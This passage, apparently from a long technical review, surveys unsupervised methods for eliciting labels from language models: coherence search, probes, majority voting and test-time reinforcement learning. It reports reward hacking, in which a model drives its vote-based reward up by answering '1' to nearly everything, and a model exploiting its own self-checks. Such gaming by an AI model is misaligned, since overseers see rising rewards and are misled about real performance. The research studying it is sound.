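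They also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and they used these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But these scores came from another reward model rather than an answer key. In a direct test, the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

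In another experiment, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, without mentioning this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. They concluded that the method can only find concepts that are salient to the model, which here means concepts it already associates with the task. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the right concept is available but a wrong one is more salient.

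### How much simpler methods achieve

Wen and colleagues initially thought their results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on an unlabeled copy of the data to make sure no labels had leaked in. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) then asked which parts of ICM were responsible for its success.

They found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. In bootstrapped prompting, the model first labels some claims without any examples. It then labels claims again with eight of these labelled claims as examples in its prompt, and up to 128 of the newly labelled claims go into the final prompt. The procedure never calculates mutual predictability, although repeating it may increase it indirectly.

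On Wen and colleagues' training sets of 2,048 to 2,560 examples, the simple methods closed most of the gap to correct labels. For chatbot replies, even one example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of that reached with a prompt full of correct labels. The examples helped mostly by showing the model the format of the task. Correct labels mattered more for school maths, where accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

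Using all the available training data, more than ten times as much, raised accuracy with correct labels by about 10 percentage points. The simple methods mostly failed to improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. Matching the accuracy of correct labels on a small training set may therefore show only that both sets of labels are good enough to identify the task for the model. With more data, the model can also learn something new from correct labels, while its own labels repeat the answers it would already give.

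Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger sets, and doing so would have taken a prohibitive amount of computation. Each step checks a label against all the others, so the computation grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapped prompting labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

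They also had trouble reproducing the original results with Wen and colleagues' code and settings. On chatbot replies, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop, but identifying the peak requires the correct labels.

They found two further reasons to treat the published figures with caution. The original prompts ended in a stray space, which makes Llama models more likely to predict a number next and may have lowered some of the scores. More seriously, the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaked information from the answer key. The dataset lists several answers to each question, and the rule allowed two answers to share a label only if the key gave them the same one. For some questions, every listed answer is false, so the rule permitted only all True or all False. All False was the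 obvious choice because the answers plainly contradicted each other. ICM's 90.9% on that dataset may be partly due to this leak, even though the file it worked from contained no labels.

### Moral judgements and other people's opinions

Moral questions are a natural use for ICM, since there is no answer key to train on. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried it on four open models. On a sample from Norm Bank, which collects crowdsourced judgements about everyday behaviour, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. The results varied more on ETHICS, a dataset covering several schools of moral thought. For common-sense judgements, such as whether it was wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, ICM raised one small model's accuracy from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences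 is more pleasant, the same model's accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who labelled the data. The ETHICS labellers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset includes only items on which enough of them agreed, for example four out of five. The scores therefore show that ICM can recover a consensus where one exists, but they are little evidence of how it would handle a moral dispute.

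Alizadeh and colleagues also used 8,094 statements that particular groups of people have, or should have, some human right. ICM gave the wrong answer to 4.1% of them, compared with 11.97% for the pretrained models and 9.85% for chatbot versions. The researchers interpret this as a reduction in social bias. But the test measures how consistently a model affirms the rights, so labelling everything True would produce a perfect score, and identical labels also score well on mutual predictability. Some of the statements are also about rights people actually have, so a model that denied one might be biased or might be correctly describing a country's laws.

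A model can also contain several coherent sets of opinions. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer how people from different countries would answer survey questions. With ICM's labels as examples, models predicted the answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for labels from the actual surveys. Labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent led to worse predictions. The method helped considerably for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and reduced accuracy for Brazil.

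These results are good if the aim is to represent many points of view, but they are a problem for anyone who hopes that coherence will lead to the truth, because people in different countries disagree and the model can often continue their answers equally well. Farquhar and colleagues suspected this problem when they doubted that the list of truth-like features would be short. The survey experiment used prompts about a particular group's opinions, so it doesn't show how many coherent sets of answers compete when the prompt is simply about what is true.

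### Tests with harder data

Canavan and colleagues built each of their harder datasets to remove one advantage of the standard ones. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, including bootstrapped prompting, which they used in place of ICM because it takes less compute.

In the first test, the model had to say which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. The researchers added a feature to one of the solutions at random, so the feature carried no information about the answer. When the prompt included "a professor said the answer is" followed by that solution's result, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and putting the solution in the past or future tense left most within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion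 reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient feature to the model.

The professor is an artificial distraction, like the planted words and opinions in the earlier tests of CCS. The next two datasets contained natural distractions. On the fact-checked political statements, where CCS and PCA probes followed political leaning instead of accuracy, every other method except ensembles of PCA probes did the same, even though leaning and accuracy were uncorrelated in the data.

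In the other dataset, of comments on news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which had failed on the first dataset. The PCA ensembles had avoided this kind of error on the first dataset but made it on this one. A user with an unfamiliar dataset and no labels would have no way of knowing which of the two methods to trust.

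#### Unbalanced examples

Many practical tasks involve looking for something rare, such as a forbidden clause in a pile of ordinary contracts. This could be a problem for CCS and PCA, which first subtract the average of the texts ending in Yes from each of those texts, and do the same for the texts ending in No. If every claim in the training set is false, every text ending in Yes is false and every text ending in No is true, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false.

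In practice, both methods did significantly worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. When all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as with balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising.

They then tried a more realistic task, telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples achieved an AUROC above 0.75. Scores were also low on balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same research, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute those low scores to distractions such as answer length.

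#### Questions with no right answer

The last dataset mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this with the ratio

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores for maths and Var(X) is the variance of an equal mixture of maths and political scores. If both kinds of score have the same distribution, the ratio is 50%. If the political scores have the same average as the maths scores but a tenth of the variance, it rises to 0.5 / 0.55, or 91%.

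No label-free method reached 60%, though some were good at telling correct maths from incorrect. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Other methods found the most obvious difference in the data, giving maths one range of scores and politics another. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic. A real set of contract questions would have a less obvious divide between clauses with a settled meaning and clauses that lawyers dispute.

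### Combining probes and adding easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They started with 128 or 256 random or PCA probes and added them to an ensemble one by one. If a probe disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, they reversed its answers first. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them respond to the same distraction, it also makes them reinforce that distraction. The PCA ensembles succeeded with political statements but failed with news comments, which suggests that the outcome depends on the dataset.

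The other remedy, easy-to-hard training, trains a model on labelled questions that people can answer, in the hope that it will apply what it learns to questions they can't. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on easy examples was competitive with training on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe wasn't trained on the commands, so the shortage of malicious examples could not affect it. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it achieved an AUROC of 0.87 on the commands, the best result in that test. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it achieved 0.67, worse than the 0.75 that CCS reached on balanced data.

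Even this probe, trained on correct labels, followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so training on them didn't teach the probe to ignore it. Canavan and colleagues also trained probes on a mixture of the CCS loss and the easy labels, and built ensembles that gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy statements. These methods helped only sometimes.

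Easy labels, like the simple scenes in the diamond example, may not separate the truth from what people would say. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people could predict how training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, they would not need to check the hard ones. They doubt that training on more and more checkable tasks will produce good judgement on fuzzy ones. They think training on similar tasks, with feedback from people or the model itself, better explains how current models perform on fuzzy tasks.

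### Does pretraining favour the truth?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical reason to be more optimistic. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Unlike in mutual predictability, the model predicts each answer from the earlier ones instead of from all the others. If the model's probabilities are consistent, the sum is the log probability of the whole set. Without its minus sign, the sum is also the number of bits needed to describe the set, so coherent answers compress well.

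The most coherent set of answers need not contain the most popular answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 35% put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, but only 17.5% do both. The mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits to describe and the mustard and ketchup pair takes 2.51, so the mayonnaise pair is more coherent even though mayonnaise is less popular on each food. Similarly, a misconception might be the most probable answer to one question but be left out of the most coherent set because it fits badly with the answers to others.

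They use this reasoning to answer the objection that a search for coherence could settle on a conspiracy theory. A pretrained model has learned a vast number of facts. Most false belief systems contradict some of them, which makes these systems less coherent than the truth, even when they are internally consistent. Qiu and colleagues add that the truth doesn't have to be the model's most likely answer to every question. They only require the true set of answers to be more coherent than the average set the model would produce.

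That requirement is too weak to guarantee that a search for the most coherent set of labels will return the true one. For the four claims about bats and knuckles, a model might give the popular labelling a probability of 50%, the true one 42%, and each of the two mixed ones 4%. The true labelling then takes 1.25 bits to describe and the average is 1.40, so the requirement holds. But the search would return the popular labelling, which takes only 1.00 bit.

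Qiu and colleagues do prove a link between coherence and accuracy, but it depends on labels. If N of the questions, picked at random, have known answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on those questions differs from the accuracy on all of them by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

The limit is 32 percentage points for 1,000 labelled questions, δ = 0.05 and a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe. Greater coherence or more labels would tighten it, but without any labelled questions the formula gives no limit. They argue that pretraining supplies the labels indirectly, because the model has already learned from text that contains many true answers. They conjecture that this makes coherence alone sufficient under certain conditions, and support the conjecture with an informal argument.

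Their experiments give some support to the idea. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones, then had a model with only 0.6 billion parameters judge them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one separately, but the honest ones did better when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped to predict each other. This is impressive because the small model could not have solved the problems itself. But GPT-5 had been told to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the measure would catch deception that arose naturally or that someone had trained to evade it. Sincere misconceptions are also a different case, since people who hold them don't have to avoid the truth.

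In another of their experiments, making a model's answers more coherent spread one style across different kinds of question. The model repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions, each time seeing its other answers. After 2,048 rounds it was answering the scientific questions in the emotional style, and called photosynthesis "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the example as lightly cherry-picked, and the experiment did not test whether the answers were correct. In a separate test on school maths, running the process too long reduced a small model's accuracy, which rose from 25% to an average of 46% at the best point in each run but fell to 36% by the end.

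The defence works better against famous misconceptions than these examples might suggest. On TruthfulQA, bootstrapped prompting brought a 70-billion-parameter model closer with each round to the performance it reaches with correct labels. The dataset's misconceptions are well known, so the internet contains many corrections of them, and a model can learn that the corrections fit with the rest of biology or history. But on political statements, most methods found political leaning instead of factual accuracy. The model had learned both concepts in pretraining, but political leaning was more salient. The tests did not include ICM or Qiu and colleagues' own procedure, so these might do better, but bootstrapped prompting closely resembles both.

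A mistake that nobody has corrected is harder to catch. If few texts challenge the familiar reading of confidentiality agreements, the company's contract could get the wrong label without making the set any less coherent. Qiu and colleagues say that mistaken ideologies are almost always exposed when they conflict with new observations, as the moral defence of slavery conflicted with the idea of universal human rights. If so, the defence of slavery could seem coherent until the new idea appeared, and a model trained only on earlier texts might have had no reason to reject it.

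## Majority vote over a model's own answers

Majority voting, unlike ICM, treats each question separately. It samples several answers from the model and returns the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this technique in 2022 and called it self-consistency. Their model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, but only the final answers counted in the vote. They expected different lines of correct reasoning to reach the same answer, and mistakes to lead to different answers.

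Majority voting often raises accuracy on maths problems, and researchers have since used the winning answers to train models too. A wrong majority answer does more damage in training, because it changes the model that generates the answers for the next vote.

### What extra samples do

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. A majority of nine samples is right when at least five of them are, which has a probability of

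126(0.4⁵)(0.6⁴) + 84(0.4⁶)(0.6³) + 36(0.4⁷)(0.6²) + 9(0.4⁸)(0.6) + 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.27.

The vote is less accurate than a single sample, and a bigger vote is worse still:

| Samples | Vote is right, if each sample is right 40% of the time | Vote is right, if each sample is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

With more than two answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If the model gives it 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% each, a large enough vote will almost always find it. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer. Suppose the mode is wrong and has probability u, while the right answer has probability v. They show that a vote of b samples then returns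 the right answer with a probability of at most

[1 − (√u − √v)²]ᵇ.

For u = 0.6 and v = 0.4, this gives an upper bound of 13% for 101 samples. The true figure is 2%, so the bound is loose, but it shrinks by the same factor with each added sample and approaches zero.

Li and Long sampled nine solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, to measure how often a wrong answer wins the vote. This happened on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On 6.6% of the problems for each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost. In the other failures it never appeared, so no way of counting the votes could have found it. Both models are weak by current standards, and the software limited every solution to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), which may have kept them from reaching some right answers.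 The exact rates therefore matter less than the finding that more samples would not have fixed most of these errors.

Some wrong answers win the vote by a wide margin. Researchers call an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer again and again. The system Jev made 17 unanimous errors of this kind about contracts.

Entropy also can't show whether a model's most common answer is right. It measures how spread out the answers are, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples that give each answer. It is 0 bits when all the answers are the same and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. Jev's unanimous answers all have zero entropy, so no cut-off could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A 60–40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits whichever answer is right. High entropy is still a useful warning that the model is uncertain.

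### Turning the vote into a reward

Developers often train models on maths and code by rewarding answers that pass a check, usually against an answer key. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced a version that replaces the key with a vote. They named it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because it can train a model on the very questions that a user wants answered. Each training step works as follows:

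1. The model writes several answers to a question, often 8 or 16.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Answers that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. The software compares each reward with the average for that question, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose the right answer is 15, but five of eight sampled answers are 12 and three are 15. Each 12 matches the majority and gets a reward of 1, while each 15 gets 0, so the average reward is 0.625. The reward for 12 is 0.375 above average, so training makes that answer more likely. The reward for 15 is 0.625 below average, so training makes it less likely. The wrong answer is then more likely to win the next vote.

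He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how fast this loop can run. If training on one vote continued until it had no further effect, the winning answer's probability would go from p to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. In other words, each round multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/β). If that factor is 2, a wrong answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, 86%, 92% and 96%, while the right answer falls from 40% to 4%. Real training steps go only part of the way. But He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and each step raises its probability, that probability approaches 1.

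Once every sample gives the same answer, all the rewards equal the average and the model stops changing. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this state is also stable, because an occasional different answer earns a below-average reward and training suppresses it.

In their own experiments, they used voting to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on test problems without the answers. Before training, the model solved 7 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, in at least one of 16 attempts. Afterwards it solved only 2, but on every attempt. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, so the average alone would have hidden the loss.

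*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the votes on MATH-500 problems that the same Llama model ended up getting wrong. The right answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training, but almost never by the final third. Some decline was inevitable because the problems were selected for ending in a wrong answer, but the model could initially answer many of them correctly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, reports that across three models in that work, training lost 21.6% of the problems and gained 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

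Rewarding low entropy instead of agreement has a similar effect. He et al. trained a small model on each of 25 maths problems separately. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

### When every answer becomes 1

A model can get stuck on wrong answers to some questions and still be useful on others. In a full collapse, its answers no longer depend on the question.

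Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems with rewards based on the majority vote among its own answers. Each answer earned one point for matching the majority and one for using the required format. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of a possible 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model was answering "1" to nearly every problem, and its remaining accuracy came entirely from the roughly 2.4% of problems whose answer is 1.

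This is reward hacking, because the model raised its reward by exploiting an error in how the software computes it instead of getting better at maths. The reasoning sometimes remained sound even when the answers got worse. In one example, the model correctly solved an equation to get −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of the network, in which some parameters make an answer such as "1" more likely on every question. If "1" happens to win more votes than other answers, training raises those parameters, and "1" starts to win on questions where it was previously rare. Training also usually penalizes each token that departs from what the original model would be likely to write, so changing the short answer at the end is penalized much less than changing the whole solution. Their measurements fit this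 account, since the answer tokens drifted much further from the original model than the reasoning did.

A study by He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent such failures. It tested five label-free rewards, including majority voting and several measures of confidence, on about 17,000 maths problems. Performance typically rose at first and then fell, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led the model to write very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy produced repetitive text. In a similar run on open-ended writing tasks, Ye and colleagues found that a model trained for low entropy came to answer almost every request with three dots.

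Without an answer key, the developer would see the reward approach its maximum and might mistake this for success. They could still easily detect this collapse without labels, because every answer is 1. The same check would not detect wrong answers that differ from one question to the next.

Stronger models take longer to collapse. Ye and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% before slipping to 75.1%. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with extra training in reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout, while the share for a related model without that training fell to almost zero by step 200. They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with an answer key, and the predictions held up well across seven models. They define collapse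 as the point where the accuracy of the rewards drops below 1%, so finding it requires an answer key, even though they describe the measure as needing no labels.

The number of training problems also matters. With the number of steps fixed at 600, training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. He et al. then picked 32 problems on which the initial majority was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to these problems, yet it improved on two other sets of maths problems. Training this way can therefore improve a model without giving a user correct answers to the training problems.

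### How training can work when most labels are wrong

Despite these failures, the gains can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that Zuo and colleagues' method raised one model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

Both figures are possible because the software rewards each answer separately. Suppose the right answer is 15 and eight samples give 12, 12, 7, 9, 20, 31, 40 and 64. The pseudo-label is 12, which is wrong, so the two 12s are wrongly rewarded. The other six answers are also wrong but correctly get no reward, so six of the eight rewards are right.

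The high reward accuracy makes the labels look less harmful than they are. In the example, every answer that earned a positive reward was wrong, so training on this question alone would teach the model to say 12. Reward accuracy is high only because the wrong answers differ from one another. If training made the model say 12 every time, it would fall from 75% to zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which it fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

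Some of the reported gains may have little to do with the vote. Training one popular maths model with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The same model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems when shown only the first 60% of their text, which suggests it had seen them before. Gupta and Joshi say that researchers still disagree about why random rewards help, and that the effect is much weaker in other model families.

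### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) offers a better explanation. Each question contributes a gradient, the direction in which its rewards would change the model's parameters. A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions, 256 in the paper's main experiment, and makes a single change to the parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question, and the effect of wrong labels depends mainly on whether their gradients point the same way across many questions.

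For B gradients of typical length s, the total has a squared length of

B s² [1 + (B − 1)ρ],

where ρ is their average alignment: 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 256 unrelated gradients, the total is 16 times as long as a typical one. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for gradients based on correct labels, on questions where the majority was right. That sounds tiny, but it makes the total about 41 times as long. The errors caused by wrong votes had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, similar to that of random rewards. In a large batch, the useful part of the update grows much faster than the errors.

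A hidden-key test on five models compared two updates calculated from the same sampled answers, one using the votes and the other using an answer key. After correction for noise in the choice of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error.

They also deliberately corrupted correct rewards, either by flipping some at random or by flipping the same share with a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows how well the resulting update matched the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and negative numbers mean it points away. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.

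| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The result explains how majority voting can correct its own errors. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation in the samples would produce.

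But the run lasted only 20 steps, and the errors at successive steps were slightly aligned, so they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. Training with an answer key raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to do worst where many questions share a misconception, or where training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

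Their account also fits the collapse into "1". Different wrong answers mostly cancel out, but once the same wrong answer wins on many questions, the errors all push in one direction. Contracts could start out that way, since most of Jev's unanimous errors were definite answers where the contract was silent. Nobody trained Jev on those votes, but a larger batch would not remove such errors.

### Which answer wins is settled early

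The proof by He et al. assumes that the answer with the most votes at the start stays ahead. But when two answers are close, the runner-up can overtake the leader through luck in the first few votes. In November, Hwang, Park et al. (2026) derived the probability of such an overtaking in *The Race Is Decided Early!*.

They studied questions whose answers are single tokens, such as the letters in a multiple-choice exam. A model gives each letter a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Let ζ be the gap between the two leading scores and η the size of each training step. If each score can change independently and the steps are small, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

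P(Y > ζ / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal random variable and σ measures the accumulated luck in the votes. In one of their illustrations, with eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, making the steps a quarter as large would double the fraction and lower this to about 15%. Smaller steps protect whichever answer starts in front, even if it is wrong.

In a real network, the scores depend on shared parameters, so they can't change independently. As the less popular answers lose votes, their scores fall, and so do the scores of answers that the network represents similarly. If this affects one of the two leaders more than the other, the answer that starts slightly ahead may not be the one most likely to win. Before training starts, Hwang and colleagues measure how the model's scores move together and use this to compute a correction.

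They then fixed their predictions and trained three models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. A simulation based on the same measurements predicted the winning answers better than a standard statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when 64 questions shared the parameters. They counted a question as locked in when one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them.

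A developer could use such a forecast, without labels, to find the questions on which the result will be close to a coin toss. The developer couldn't use it to tell which answer is correct, and the experiments don't cover answers that follow long written reasoning.

### Adding evidence from outside the vote

The most reliable fixes check the winning answer against something other than the model's own preferences. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses formal proof. A majority vote over the model's answers picks the winner as usual, then other software translates the problem and the winning answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the software finds a valid proof, the answers that match the winner get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

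When the method finds no proof, it lowers the reward for the majority answer and divides the remaining reward among the others, favouring the more common ones. The rewards add up to zero, so training continues without endorsing the majority. The method can penalise a correct answer if it fails to find a proof, and it can reward a wrong answer for being the most popular alternative.

Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained with correct answers, and that only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. The approach also works only on problems that software can translate into formal mathematics, which rules out most questions about contracts.

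A weaker check can still improve a vote if it passes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but it does more damage when it can eliminate answers than when it only adds weight to them. In work by Liao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a checker with access to software tools examined the sampled answers, and those that passed counted for more in the vote. Suppose that five samples say 12 and three say 15, and that two of the 15s pass. If a passing answer counts as four votes, 15 wins by nine votes to five. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, yet the weighted votes beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse.

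Another option is to label some of the problems correctly. In a third study in the survey, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. This is the only one of these repairs that a company with many confidentiality agreements could readily copy, by paying a lawyer to read one in five. Choosing which agreements to read would still be difficult if the model is confidently wrong about the important ones.

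He and colleagues point out that answers to some tasks are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as in the number game Countdown, where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They had a model check its own solutions and used its verdicts as rewards. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model learned to exploit its own checking. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of problems solved kept rising. An instruction-trained version went from solving just over 60% of problems to more than 80%.

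### Making the vote more stable

Other researchers have kept the vote as the only source of reward and tried to prevent the collapse by changing how the model learns from it. Ye and colleagues got the best results in their comparison by excluding the answer tokens from the update. Training then adjusts only the reasoning before the answer, so the model can't raise its reward just by learning to write "1". They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward with each answer's share of the vote.

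With this method, the 14-billion-parameter model finished at 80.3%, close to its peak, whereas it had slipped to 75.1% with ordinary voting. Small models stayed stable through ten passes over the training data. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of their normal update, instead of none, was also safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters caused a rapid collapse.

Most alternatives did worse. Voting across reworded versions of each question, covered in the next section, still failed in long runs. Taking 64 samples per question instead of 16 more than tripled the training time and slightly lowered the average score. Ye and colleagues suggest that larger samples make it easier for a wrong answer to gain steady support. When they used rewards from separate models trained to grade reasoning steps, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2% within 40 training steps.

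Gupta and Joshi conclude from several studies that stabilisers without an outside signal delay collapse but can't correct a systematically wrong consensus. The masked runs did not collapse before they ended, so "delay" may understate how well that method works. The claim that these methods can't correct a wrong consensus is harder to dispute, because five votes for 12 and three for 15 produce the same rewards whichever answer is right. Masking the answer tokens changes which parts of the response training adjusts, but if the right answer is 15, training still strengthens the reasoning that leads to 12.

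## Consistency checks across related questions

A consistency check compares a model's answers to different questions whose true answers must fit together. It can sometimes expose an error that sampling the same question again would miss because the model makes it every time.

### What a contradiction proves

Fluri and colleagues describe these checks with a general rule. Suppose that questions x₁, x₂ and so on stand in some relation P, for example because one is the negation of the other. Their true answers must then satisfy a second relation Q, for example that one is yes and the other no. A model f passes the check if

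P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A single failure proves that at least one answer is wrong, because the true answers would have satisfied Q, but it doesn't show which one. Passing doesn't prove that the answers are true, because false answers can satisfy Q too.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its negation, and will buy tickets at those prices. One ticket pays 1 if the event happens, and the other pays 1 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays the forecaster 1 and keeps 0.10 whatever happens.

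A second forecaster gives the event 0.90 and its negation 0.10. These add up to 1, so no bettor can be certain of a profit, but the event might still never happen. The Brier score, often used to grade forecasters, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and lower scores are better. If the event never happens, the consistent forecaster scores 0.81 and the inconsistent one 0.36.

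The table lists the main checks, each with a useless strategy that passes it:

| Check | What must hold | Useless strategy that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | Answer 50% to everything |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | Answer 50% to everything |
| Order of options | The choice stays the same when the options change places | Always choose the longest option |
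| Monotonicity | Winning by at least 5% is no likelier than winning by at least 1% | Answer 50% to everything |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Invent one future and treat it as certain |
| Transitivity | A judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Always prefer the longer text |

The conditional check is harder to pass by accident. Answering 50% to everything fails it, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But a forecaster who is certain of one invented future passes all the probability checks, as does any forecaster whose probabilities come from a single distribution over possible futures. The rules of probability don't determine which future is real, just as the negation rule in CCS doesn't determine which feature represents truth.

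### Chess engines and legal judgements

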